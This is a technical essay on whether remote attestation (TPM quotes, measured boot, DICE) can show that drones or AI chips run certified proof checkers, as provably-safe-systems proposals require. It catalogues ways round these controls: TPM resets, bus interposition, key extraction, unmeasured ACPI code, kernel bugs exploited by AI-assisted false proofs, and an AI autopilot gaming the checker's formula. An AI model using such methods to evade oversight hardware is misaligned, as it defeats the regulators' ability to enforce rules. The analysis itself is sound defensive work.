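# Remote attestation as evidence that enforcement devices run certified proof checkers

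## What remote attestation would have to show about an enforcement device

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it runs. Its ordinary uses include checking a laptop before letting it onto a company network and checking a server before sending it a hospital's patient records. Some proposals for AI safety would rely on it far more heavily. They call for machines that act only after a small built-in program has checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys a rule. The machine might be a drone, a DNA synthesiser or, as in the flexHEG proposal for AI chips, a processor in a data centre.

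An *enforcement device* is a machine or chip of this kind. The program inside it is a *proof checker*, which accepts or rejects a formal proof but does not search for one. A *certified checker* is a proof checker that an authority has approved, ideally because someone has proved the checker itself correct. Certification does not help a regulator or treaty partner who cannot tell whether the approved checker is in the machine. The machine is in someone else's hangar or laboratory, and whoever holds it may prefer to operate it without the checker.

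### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) generalised the idea in *Provably safe systems*. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking an action against a formal specification before the action takes place. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that operates under such a contract. The method extends proof-carrying code, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want drones, DNA synthesisers, AI chips and the factories that make those chips to work this way, with "meta-contracts" governing changes to the rules. They compare the guarantee to a law of physics, saying that the hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine.

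Tegmark and Omohundro choose proofs because they are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while checking a proof only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. For Metamath, a formal language that can express essentially all of mathematics, a checker takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, even if it was a hostile AI, because if a correct checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro would forbid AI to write the checker.

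Suppose that a drone's controller passes a command to the motors only if a proof comes with it that the drone will stay in permitted airspace. Write *A* for the permitted airspace, *u* for the command and *x̂* for the position and velocity that the sensors report. The proof has to establish something like this:

> for every true state *x* within *ε* of *x̂*, every wind *w* no stronger than *W*, and every moment *t* in the next *T* seconds, position(*x*, *u*, *w*, *t*) lies in *A*.

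The function "position" is a model of how the drone flies, and somebody had to choose *ε*, *W* and *T*. A sensible rule would also require that the drone can still brake or turn back after *T* seconds. The autopilot that proposes the command may be a neural network that nobody understands, but this does no harm here because the autopilot has to supply the proof and the checker verifies each step.

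No theorem forces a controller to run the checker. An owner can replace the controller's software or bypass it with a wire without contradicting any proof. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the core of the system's security rests on the hardware that checks the proofs. They want sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure to detect an intruder, and *zeroisation*, the erasure of cryptographic keys once the sensors detect one. They name Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX, which both set aside a protected part of a processor, as existing steps in this direction. They leave proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack as a research problem for others.

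An aviation authority needs a message that only a drone in the right condition could have sent, because it can learn little from watching the drone fly. If the drone leaves its airspace, the authority knows something is wrong, but a drone that stays inside may have a working checker or merely an owner who has behaved so far. Zeroisation gives the authority slightly more evidence, because a drone that has erased its keys can no longer sign anything. But a drone with a flat battery or a jammed radio also goes silent, and one whose owner got past the sensors still has its keys and can keep signing.

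### Evidence and the parties who handle it

Such a message depends on a few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that give the same string under a sound hash function, so the string can be used to identify the file. A *measurement* is a hash of software or configuration that the device has recorded. A device makes a *digital signature* with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The private key that signs attestation evidence is the *attestation key*. A *certificate* is a signed statement about a public key, such as a manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to one of its drones. A *nonce* is an unpredictable number that is used only once. The party requesting evidence sends a new nonce each time and the device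 must sign it, which prevents anyone from answering with a recording of an earlier valid reply.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The document sorts the parties by role. The *attester* is the device that produces the evidence. The *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. The verifier needs *endorsements*, in which someone (usually the manufacturer) vouches that the device can measure its software and guard its keys. It also needs *reference values*, the measurements it expects from approved software.

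With the drone, the controller is the attester, a testing institute could be the verifier, and the aviation authority is the relying party. The institute sends a nonce *n*. The controller takes the measurement *m* of its code, signs *m* and *n* together with its attestation key, and returns the result with its certificate. The institute then makes four checks:

- the certificate comes from a manufacturer that it trusts;
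- the signature fits the public key in the certificate;
- the nonce is the one that it sent;
- *m* is among the reference values.

If all four succeed, the institute signs a result and the authority decides what the drone may do.

A separate verifier is useful because not every relying party can appraise the evidence itself. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, from the IETF working group behind RFC 9334, explains that the evidence can be too complex for that. The result can reach the authority by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the drone fetches the signed result from the institute and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the drone gives its evidence to the authority, which forwards it to the institute. The passport model suits a drone that flies out of radio contact, but the result is older.

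Separating the roles also addresses a weakness of any log that a machine keeps about itself, which is that "the witness is also the suspect" (Sokolov 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). Sokolov tested the exchange of messages on an emulated TPM, a software imitation of the security chip that stores and signs measurements. The signed evidence covered a fresh nonce and the hash of a record of an AI agent's actions. Evidence from the approved state passed. When Sokolov changed a measurement that stood for the AI model, the signature was still valid but the measurements no longer matched the reference values. Replayed evidence failed because its nonce was old, and a forged record failed because its hash differed from the signed one. Because the chip was emulated, the trial tested the logic of the messages but not whether a real chip would protect its key.

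RFC 9334 includes a use that seems similar to the drone case, in which a controller in a chemical plant or power grid accepts commands only from requesters that have passed attestation. There the dangerous equipment is the relying party, so the valve stays shut when attestation fails. With an enforcement device, the dangerous equipment is the attester, so a failed attestation informs the authority but does not by itself stop the drone. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a partial remedy, hardware that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. An authority could issue tokens only to drones with fresh evidence. However, the drone's own hardware would have to enforce the need for tokens, so the authority would still need to know what is inside the drone.

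### Six claims

For the authority to conclude that the drone obeys the airspace rule, six things must be true together.

1. The device is genuine. The attestation key lives in hardware of the endorsed type, and not in a program on somebody's laptop that imitates a drone.
2. The measurement is accurate. The hash in the evidence is the hash of the code that the controller loaded. Devices commonly arrange this at start-up, with each layer of software measuring the next before starting it.
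3. The measured code is the certified checker. A hash identifies a file without revealing what the file does, so someone has to connect the string to a program and the program to a proof of its correctness.
4. The checker is still running. An attacker may have altered the program in memory since the measurement.
5. The checker controls the output. If a second circuit can drive the motors, a perfect checker may sit beside it and check nothing that matters.
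6. The evidence comes from this device. An owner with two drones could let the honest one answer for the other.

The standard exchange of messages addresses some of these questions much more directly than others. Endorsements and certificates address whether the device is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues require that the measured software cannot give false information to the component that measures it, and that a verifier cannot be tricked into accepting evidence from a different, more trustworthy environment, but they leave it to designers to meet these requirements. They also note that the device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so the evidence cannot show that the checker is still running. A nonce shows that the device signed after the nonce was created, but the measurement may be older, since a device may store a value at start-up and sign it days later.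 Whether the checker controls the motors depends on the drone's wiring and software design, which the verifier can learn about only from someone who has examined them.

The authority's doubts about the six claims also add up. If it were 95% sure of each claim and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 74% sure of all six. The 95% is an illustrative figure, and assuming independence is optimistic because an opponent will look for the weakest claim.

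### Three adversaries

How weak each claim is depends on the opponent. The least capable of the three considered here is *remote software*, which can reach the drone only through its digital interfaces. It could be malware, or an AI system that writes the motor commands and probes the controller for bugs. It mainly threatens the claim that the checker is still running, but it also threatens the accuracy of the measurement if it can corrupt the measuring code. Designers defend against it by isolating the attestation key and the measuring code from the rest of the software, for example with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that provides this isolation.

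An *owner with physical access* can work on the drone for as long as necessary. The owner can open the chip's package, disturb its power supply or clock until it makes an exploitable error, or read secrets from its power consumption and radio emissions. Birkholz and colleagues reserve their highest level of protection, specialised hardware, for such attacks. An owner who extracts the attestation key can sign any measurement. Even without the key, an owner can rewire the motors or relay another drone's answers. Birkholz and colleagues note that companies often avoid the problem by trusting only devices on their own premises. A regulator cannot do that, because the drones belong to the people it regulates.

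A *dishonest manufacturer* is a worse problem. If the factory generates attestation keys outside the devices and copies them in, it can keep the copies. If the devices generate their own keys, the factory can still endorse a key that no real device holds. It can also alter the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip's circuitry, where a rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A verifier would see nothing wrong, because the evidence carries a valid endorsement from the manufacturer that altered the chip. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the vendor and the verifier rather than removing the need for it. In a treaty between states that each make their own chips, the manufacturer may be the most important adversary. The other side would then need evidence from outside the protocol, such as supervised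 production or the inspection of sample chips.

### Whether a proof can be about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised an older and broader objection than any of these attacks in 1988, when he argued that a proof of a program concerns a mathematical model and cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, brings this argument against Tegmark and Omohundro. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and verification does not address the rest. DNA synthesis looks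 harder still, since Dickson thinks that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about DNA in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling the necessary science "wildly past the state of the art".

Omohundro has answered both critics. He replies to the DNA objection that a biosafety board would approve and sign sequences, and the synthesiser would have to refuse any without a signature; nobody proposed computing harm from first principles. On physics, he replies that the basic laws governing everyday matter are known, that each branch of engineering has working models built on them, and that designers can choose devices whose safety is easy to prove. These answers are persuasive about the rule, but less so about the device that enforces it. Checking a signature is simple, but the guarantee then depends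 on hardware that nobody can alter, and engineers mostly write design rules for builders who want the device to work. Omohundro grants that proofs against physical attack would have to go beyond today's common practice.

The drone example holds up fairly well in this exchange. Permitted airspace is a set of coordinates, so the rule needs no biology. The theorem covers the next few seconds of an approximate flight model, which is about as much as Dickson thinks anyone can have, and Dickson expects such onboard proofs to make drones safer. The theorem can still mislead if someone feeds the drone false satellite signals. *x̂* is then wrong by more than *ε*, and the checker correctly accepts a proof about a place where the drone is not.

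Dickson's second objection bears directly on attestation. Even a flawless proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular device matches the machine described in the proof, because the device's circuits may differ from the design, by accident or on purpose. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee needs intensive and continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware, the source code and the tools that built it. AI companies would probably refuse this access, which would also create security risks of its own.

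Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, offers a more workable standard: every simplifying assumption behind a proof "needs to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification". Remote attestation is one way to address the assumption that the distant machine runs the code that the proof is about. It replaces the software part of Dickson's inspection with a message, which is possible because software can be hashed. Transistors and motor wiring can't be hashed, so the authority still depends on the manufacturer's word or a physical inspection for those.

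## How a device measures its software and proves its identity

When the testing institute receives a drone's evidence, it must check that the hash matches the code the controller loaded and that a genuine controller signed the hash. The usual methods for both checks come from specifications such as the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). The group is the industry consortium that designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Some TPMs are separate chips, while others are firmware running in a protected mode of the main processor.

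### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, with each program loading the next. In *measured boot*, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. Suppose the drone's controller begins with a few instructions in read-only memory, which load a bootloader. The bootloader loads an operating system, which loads the proof checker. Call the hashes of these three programs *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*.

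A TPM has 24 registers for such hashes. As *TPMSpy* (2026) explains, software cannot write to them directly and can only *extend* them:

> new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero, the drone's start-up produces

> *R₁* = H(0 || *m₁*)
>
> *R₂* = H(*R₁* || *m₂*)
>
> *R₃* = H(*R₂* || *m₃*)

The final value is no longer than a single hash, but it depends on all three measurements and on their order.

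Now suppose the owner installs a different operating system that never starts the checker. The bootloader hashes it before running it, so the register holds *R₂′* = H(*R₁* || *m₂′*). From then on the new operating system controls the machine and can extend the register with any value, including the correct hash of a checker that it hasn't run. To hide the substitution, it would need an *x* such that H(*R₂′* || *x*) = *R₃*. But *R₃* is already the hash of *R₂* joined to *m₃*, and *R₂′* differs from *R₂*, so the attacker would have to find a second input with the same hash. With a sound 256-bit hash function, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses. Extending the register many times doesn't help, because some step would still have to produce such a match. The register resets to zero only when the TPM restarts, which should happen only when the whole controller does.

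This protects the entry about the false operating system but not anything that system reports afterwards. The institute can trust *m₃* only if the operating system measured the checker correctly, and *m₂* only if the bootloader measured the operating system correctly. So it has to recognise the checker and every program that ran before it. Those earlier programs must also be free of bugs that would let an attacker take one over before it measures the next. A certified checker of a few hundred lines may run on an operating system of millions, and the checker's measurement is then only as reliable as that operating system.

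Nothing has measured the instructions in read-only memory, which run first. The Trusted Computing Group calls such a component a *root of trust*, meaning that others have to trust it because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. The group requires one root for measuring, one for storing the measurements and one for reporting them. In the drone, the processor's first instructions take the measurements, and the TPM stores and reports them. A buyer can't test whether a root behaves properly but can find out how it was built, which is why certificates and expert evaluations matter so much in this field.

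### Recording and refusing

Under the Trusted Computing Group's design for measured boot, a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. *Secure boot*, which is easy to confuse with measured boot, instead has each stage check a digital signature on the next and refuse to start anything without a valid one.

*Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026), a practitioner's account of using TPMs across a fleet of servers, points out that measured boot can expose a malicious driver that secure boot would let through because its signature is valid. The same applies to an old checker with a known flaw, since its signature is still valid but its hash differs from that of the current version.

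Secure boot could keep a drone with an unapproved checker on the ground, but the aviation authority would have to trust the owner's claim that secure boot was on. Measured boot gives the authority evidence instead. As the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out, this evidence improves security only if someone acts on it.

A TPM can use the measurements it records to refuse access to a secret. This is called *sealing*. The TPM encrypts the secret and releases it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Wisehart describes servers that seal their disk-encryption keys, so a server that starts the wrong software can't read its files. A drone could seal the key that decrypts its motor-control software in the same way. Approved updates also change the registers, however, so the TPM needs a way to accept new values, usually a policy signed by an authority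 it recognises. Whoever holds that signing key could also approve a controller without a checker. Sealing also does little against an owner who has already copied the decrypted motor-control software from memory.

### Quotes and event logs

When the institute asks for evidence, it sends its nonce and the TPM returns a *quote*, which is a signature over a structure containing the nonce and a digest of the selected registers. Because one signature covers both, nobody can attach a new nonce to old register values. The structure also contains the TPM's firmware version and a count of its resets, which the institute can compare across two quotes to see whether the drone restarted between them.

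Software on the drone might forge a quote and ask the TPM to sign it. To prevent this, the TPM begins every structure it generates with a fixed marker. Its attestation key is *restricted*, meaning that the TPM uses it only on digests it computed itself, and never on outside data that begins with the marker. The institute must also check for the marker.

*TPM-Attest* (2026) applies the same exchange to online games on Linux, as an alternative to anti-cheat software that runs in the operating system's kernel. This use of a TPM is closer to the drone case than most are, because in both, the machine's owner may want to deceive the verifier.

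If a register value doesn't match the expected one, the institute can't tell from the value alone whether the owner removed the checker or a technician updated the radio driver. Real machines also record far more than three programs. The Ubuntu machine in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* added 136 entries to its registers during one start-up. The device therefore keeps an *event log*, which lists each measurement with a description.

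The institute *replays* the log. It starts from zero, applies the extend formula to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the quote. The log can sit in unprotected memory, because the replay gives a different value if anyone has deleted, altered or reordered a measurement. If the values match, the institute can judge the entries individually. Matching values confirm the hashes but not necessarily the descriptions beside them, so an entry labelled "proof checker" still needs a hash that the institute recognises.

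Starting with version 2.0 of the TPM, a quote contains only a digest of the registers. The device has to read the values separately, and they may have changed by then. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the values before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until its digest matches them.

### From the maker's certificate to the attestation key

A correct signature is weak evidence unless the institute knows that the key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM contains a secret seed, from which it derives an *endorsement key* pair. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half, without which the institute could not tell the endorsement key from one generated on a laptop. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2022) forbids the TPM to expose the private half.

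The standard endorsement key decrypts messages and doesn't sign quotes. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for signing, so the institute has to establish that both keys are in the same TPM. It can do so by a challenge, which *Peacock* (2026) summarises and the Trusted Computing Group sets out in full:

1. The controller sends the endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
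2. The institute checks the certificate. It then encrypts a random secret so that only the certified endorsement key can recover it, and ties the secret to an identifier of the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret, but releases it only if it has loaded the attestation key with that identifier.
4. The controller returns the secret, and the institute accepts the attestation key.

All this concerns only the TPM. An owner could unsolder a genuine TPM from a drone and wire it to a laptop that feeds it suitable measurements. To address this, the Trusted Computing Group defines a second document, the *platform certificate*, in which the machine's maker vouches that the machine contains this TPM and a trusted path to it from the measuring code. For an enforcement device, this certificate is at least as important as the first. But it describes the machine as it left the factory, and an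 owner can make it out of date by altering the hardware.

### DICE: deriving identity from the software

Many small controllers have no TPM. For these the consortium designed the *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, or DICE, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) is the governing document. DICE needs a secret that is unique to the chip, *s₀*, and a small engine that runs whenever the chip resets. The engine hashes the first layer of code and mixes the hash with the secret:

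> *s₁* = H(*s₀* || H(first code))

It then blocks all access to *s₀* until the next reset, passes *s₁* to the first code and starts that code. The function is one-way, so knowing *s₁* and the code doesn't reveal *s₀*. The specification also allows HMAC, a keyed hash that uses the secret as its key and protects the secret better than plain hashing does.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats this step at every layer. Writing F for the mixing function, the drone's controller computes

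> *s₁* = F(*s₀*, *m₁*),  *s₂* = F(*s₁*, *m₂*),  *s₃* = F(*s₂*, *m₃*)

Each layer has to destroy or lock away its own secret before the next one starts. It also derives a key pair for the next layer from the new secret and signs a certificate that records the public key and the next layer's measurement. At the factory, an outside authority certifies the public key that the chip derives from *s₀*. The institute thus receives a chain of certificates that runs from that authority through the chip, bootloader and operating system to the checker. The checker can sign the institute's nonce with the last key in the chain.

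If the owner alters the checker, its hash becomes *m₃′* and the operating system computes *s₃′* = F(*s₂*, *m₃′*), which produces a different key pair. To sign with the old key, the altered checker would need *s₃*, but computing *s₃* requires *s₂*, which the operating system has already made inaccessible. Altering the operating system too doesn't help, because an altered operating system would never receive *s₂*. The institute sees an unfamiliar key whose certificate contains an unapproved hash. With a TPM, the same key would instead sign a different register value.

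Google's profile mixes in configuration data and a *mode*, such as normal, debug or recovery, along with the code. An approved checker that starts in debug mode therefore gets a different key from the same checker in normal mode. Legitimate updates also change the key, but the layer below issues a new certificate at the next start, and the chip's own key stays the same.

DICE is cheap, but the software being attested may hold the secret from which its attestation key is derived, whereas a TPM keeps its attestation key internal. If a bug in an approved checker leaks *s₃*, whoever obtains it can impersonate that checker on that drone. Fixing the bug gives the program a new hash and hence a new secret, after which verifiers must stop accepting the old version.

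Nothing measures the engine either. Some chips let the manufacturer update it, and the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that such changes don't normally affect the derived secrets, so the institute couldn't detect them. The manufacturer may also know *s₀*, depending on how the factory installs it. In one of the methods Google accepts, the factory's systems generate the secret outside the chip, program it in and delete their copy. In another, the chip combines its own randomness with randomness from outside, which leaves a dishonest manufacturer less to copy if the chip works as described. Researchers have formally verified one implementation, DICE\*. Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, builds on the same scheme.

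### Tracking and anonymous attestation

If a drone shows the same endorsement key to every airport, landowner and customer, they can easily track it by pooling their records. The Trusted Computing Group therefore recommends different attestation keys for different purposes. An *attestation certificate authority* checks the endorsement key once and certifies each attestation key as belonging to a genuine but unnamed TPM. Airports then see unrelated keys, but the certificate authority knows which TPM is behind each one.

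Other fields in a quote can identify a device even when the key doesn't, because few TPMs share exactly the same firmware version and number of resets. The TPM therefore disguises these values by adding an offset that differs for each key. Someone who compares two quotes from the same key can still see how many resets came between them, but can't use the reset totals to match quotes from different keys.

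*Direct anonymous attestation* removes the need to trust the certificate authority to keep the TPM's identity secret. An issuer checks once that the TPM is genuine and signs a credential for a secret that only the TPM holds. For each later quote, the TPM shows that it has such a credential using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The TPM randomises each proof, so even the issuer and verifier working together can't tell which TPM made it. TPM 2.0 supports an elliptic-curve version and leaves the quote's signing-key identifier blank.

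Full anonymity is a poor fit for an enforcement regime, because the authority couldn't tell if one compliant drone was producing the attestations for ten. A variant of anonymous attestation gives each TPM a fixed pseudonym for each relying party, so the authority could count distinct drones, but airports and customers couldn't match their records with the authority's. For ordinary drones, a regulator would probably prefer a plain identity, like the registration number on an aircraft. Pseudonyms seem more useful in a treaty on AI chips, where a state might agree to prove how many compliant chips it has without letting others trace each chip from site to site.

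### Inputs that the record leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the measurements cover whatever can affect the checker. A recent attack on cloud computers shows how easily measurements can miss something. A *confidential virtual machine* is a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures its initial contents, so customers don't have to trust the cloud provider that runs it.

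Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) showed in *BadAML* that a malicious cloud provider could run its own code inside an attested machine. The attack uses ACPI, an old standard through which an operating system learns about a machine's hardware and power controls. Some of this information comes as a program in a language called AML, which the operating system runs in an interpreter that can access all of the machine's memory. In a cloud, the provider's software supplies that program through an interface that the start-up measurement may not cover. The researchers demonstrated the attack on both Linux and Windows, and in each case the attestation was the same as for an untouched machine. The cryptography worked and the measurements were accurate, but they did not include the AML program.

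Exposure to the attack depends on the configuration. According to Corgea's advisory *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, the attack affected installations of a tool called Contrast on AMD processors but not those using Intel's TDX, where the measurements covered the contents of the ACPI tables. Even when the tables are measured, the customer needs to know which ones are harmless, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google Cloud publishes no signed values for its tables.

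Takekoshi and colleagues raise the same difficulty, asking who would audit tables that come from an untrusted provider. Turning ACPI off would break compatibility. They prefer a sandbox that keeps AML code out of encrypted memory, which holds the operating system and the customer's data, but lets it use the unencrypted memory it needs to control devices. The sandbox blocked the attack on 18 configurations from four cloud providers, and legitimate AML code still worked. Each memory access by AML code took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly occur at start-up. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a proposed patch to the Linux kernel, would add a similar guard.

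The drone could have the same fault in a simpler form. If its map of permitted airspace is in a separate file that the checker reads after starting and nobody measures, the owner can redraw the map without changing the checker. The quote will still be genuine and the checker will still verify every proof correctly, but the drone can fly over the airport. The map, the limits on wind and sensor error, and any other settings that the proof relies on have to go into the record with the code. A live satellite signal can't be included, because no one knows its correct value in advance.

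### False measurements and attacks on the TPM

The chain also fails if its first link reports false or incomplete measurements. *BootKeeper* (2019) presents a tool that checks start-up firmware for such flaws. In one test, the firmware hashed itself correctly but overwrote the result before sending it to the TPM. Other variants put malicious functions in an area that the firmware did not measure. The tool uses *symbolic execution*, which follows a program's possible paths with symbols in place of actual data, and it found the instruction that replaced the true measurements.

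An inspector with a copy of the firmware could use such a tool before approving it. The tool can't show that a distant drone contains the same copy, since firmware written to deceive would report the approved hash. For the report to be more trustworthy, hardware has to take the first measurement. In the log that strongSwan published, the first entry added to a register records that Intel's Boot Guard, a processor feature, had measured the first stage of the firmware. Some processors can also start a new chain while the machine is running. The processor then measures and protects a chosen piece of memory, so the result needn't depend on everything that has run since power-on.

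The registers also have a weakness when the TPM is a separate chip. Bernhard Kauer found in 2004 that an attacker could reset one early TPM without resetting the computer. The reset returned the registers to their starting values while the attacker's software kept running, and that software could then extend them with the measurements of an approved start-up. The older *tpm commands specification* also warns that untrusted software might clear the registers and imitate the first stage.

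*Not Discrete Enough* (2026) reproduces Kauer's attack on a recent laptop and a recent desktop, both with TPM 2.0 and Windows 11. Brief physical access was enough to release the sealed key and decrypt the whole Windows drive. The experiment concerned sealing, but Kauer had already observed that the reset also breaks remote attestation, because the attacker can reproduce any register value. The attack would increase the reset count in the quote, but so does switching the drone off and on, which its owner may do at any time.

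The wires between the processor and a separate TPM are exposed for a similar reason. The TPM receives information about the rest of the machine only through that connection. Hardware attached to the wires could block the real measurements and send approved ones instead, and the TPM would sign them. Software on the drone can't do this, but an owner with the tools to modify the hardware may be able to. Encrypting or authenticating the traffic would require the first stage to hold a secret that the owner can't read, which again requires protected hardware in the processor.

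Moving the TPM into the processor removes both the separate reset and the exposed wires, but the key still has to be safe there. *TPM-FAIL* found that the time taken to make a signature varied slightly with secret values, both in Intel's firmware TPM and in a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. An elliptic-curve signature uses a fresh secret number each time, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. The timing revealed a little about each number, and lattice mathematics can combine many such hints to recover the key. This took about 1,300 observations and less than two minutes for the Intel TPM. The STMicroelectronics chip needed fewer than 40,000 observations, although it was certified at level EAL4+ of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

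Trust in a root is supposed to rest on assurances like that certificate, but the certified chip leaked its key. Both manufacturers fixed the fault with new firmware. New firmware does not secure a key that an owner has already copied, so the device would also need a new key.

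## Linking a measured hash to a certified checker

Suppose that the drone's quote is genuine and its measurements are accurate. The testing institute then has a list of hashes, and the event log labels one of them "proof checker". Nobody can work out from a 256-bit number what a program does, so the institute needs four more facts:

- the hash belongs to a particular *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the processor executes;
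- a compiler produced that binary from particular source code;
- a theorem shows that the source code is a correct proof checker;
- an authority has examined the theorem and its assumptions and has approved the checker.

Anyone who has the binary can confirm the first fact in seconds. The institute often won't have the binary, because the vendor of proprietary software may supply only the reference value. The institute then learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*) and has to take the vendor's word for everything else.

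### A checker with a theorem about its machine code

The strongest theorems concern checkers for a simple logic. A *SAT solver* takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. If there are none, the formula is *unsatisfiable*, and the solver can write out a proof of that. Questions about finite quantities often fit this form. For example, an engineer could round positions and wind speeds to a fixed number of bits and write a formula that has a solution exactly when a motor command could take the drone out of its airspace in the next *T* seconds. A proof that the formula is unsatisfiable then shows that the command is safe, provided the flight model is accurate.

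The formula is a list of *clauses*, all of which have to hold:

> (*a* or *b*), (*a* or not *b*), (not *a* or *c*), (not *a* or not *c*)

If *a* were false, the first two clauses would make *b* both true and false, so the proof can add the clause (*a*). With *a* true, the last two clauses make *c* both true and false, so the proof can add the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. At each step, the checker confirms that adding the new clause does not make a solvable formula unsolvable. Some proof formats include hints about which earlier clauses to use, so the checker never has to search.

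Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, present a checker of this kind called cake_lpr. Other researchers had already verified the algorithms of such checkers. But unverified tools then turned the algorithm into source code, programmers added unverified code for reading files, and an unverified compiler translated the result. A bug in any of these steps could make the binary accept a false proof. Tan and colleagues closed the gaps with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. Their theorem is about the machine code. It assumes that an x64 processor executes the code under CakeML's standard conditions, and Tan, Heule and Myreen, in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, summarise what follows:

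- the program ends without crashing, though it may run out of memory;
- its only output is text on two standard channels;
- if it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula.

A program that never approved anything would also satisfy the last condition. The drone therefore has to treat no reply as a refusal, and its designers need ordinary tests to show that the program approves valid proofs.

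A larger gap is that the theorem applies to whatever formula is in the file. An autopilot that could choose the formula could submit "*a* and not *a*", with a valid one-line proof, alongside any command. The controller therefore has to build the formula itself from the command and the sensor readings. The code that does this needs to be as trustworthy as the checker, but a certificate for cake_lpr alone would not cover it.

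The theorem also assumes a model of the processor and of the operating system's file functions. If the drone's operating system can overwrite the checker's memory, the assumptions are false and the theorem doesn't apply.

The verified checker cake_lpr was slower than unverified checkers in tests. On one set of puzzles, it checked a 499-megabyte proof of about 9.5 million steps in 44 seconds, while an unverified checker written in C took 9. On another set, it was roughly ten times slower than unverified code. Tan and colleagues ran these tests on server processors with 4 GB of memory set aside for the checker, far more than a small flight controller has.

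With a theorem about the checker's machine code, a regulator can compare the bytes in the theorem with those in the drone's binary instead of trusting a compiler. The binary will also contain some code that connects the checker to the operating system, and the theorem covers that code only through a model.

CakeML's developers have built further checkers with theorems of this strength, listed on the project's *Projects* page. Candle, a complete theorem prover built with the same tools, has a soundness theorem about its machine code. Myreen (2021) reports in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that the proofs for some CakeML programs extend to the underlying hardware.

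### Lean's kernel in 2026

Many rules need a richer logic than true-or-false variables. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. Its *kernel*, which makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof, is a C++ program that has not been proved correct. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers then extended the kernel for speed in Lean 4, which introduced some soundness bugs.

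Lean4Lean is an independent checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, so that people can prove theorems about it. It could check all of Lean's mathematical library and ran 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel. Its verification was at an early stage in 2024. Carneiro had found an error in an earlier proof about Lean's type system, and several properties that a correctness proof would need were conjectures again.

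On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) describe the bug as fairly harmless, since an attacker needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a different kernel bug, in the handling of certain nested data types, and worked even through comparator. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fix came one hour after the formal report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, since fixed, and Kumar demonstrated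 that a single false proof could exploit both, as Lean's notes on the fix (2026) acknowledge. In August the developers listed further soundness fixes in Lean's release notes, including some for other faults that comparator alone would not have caught.

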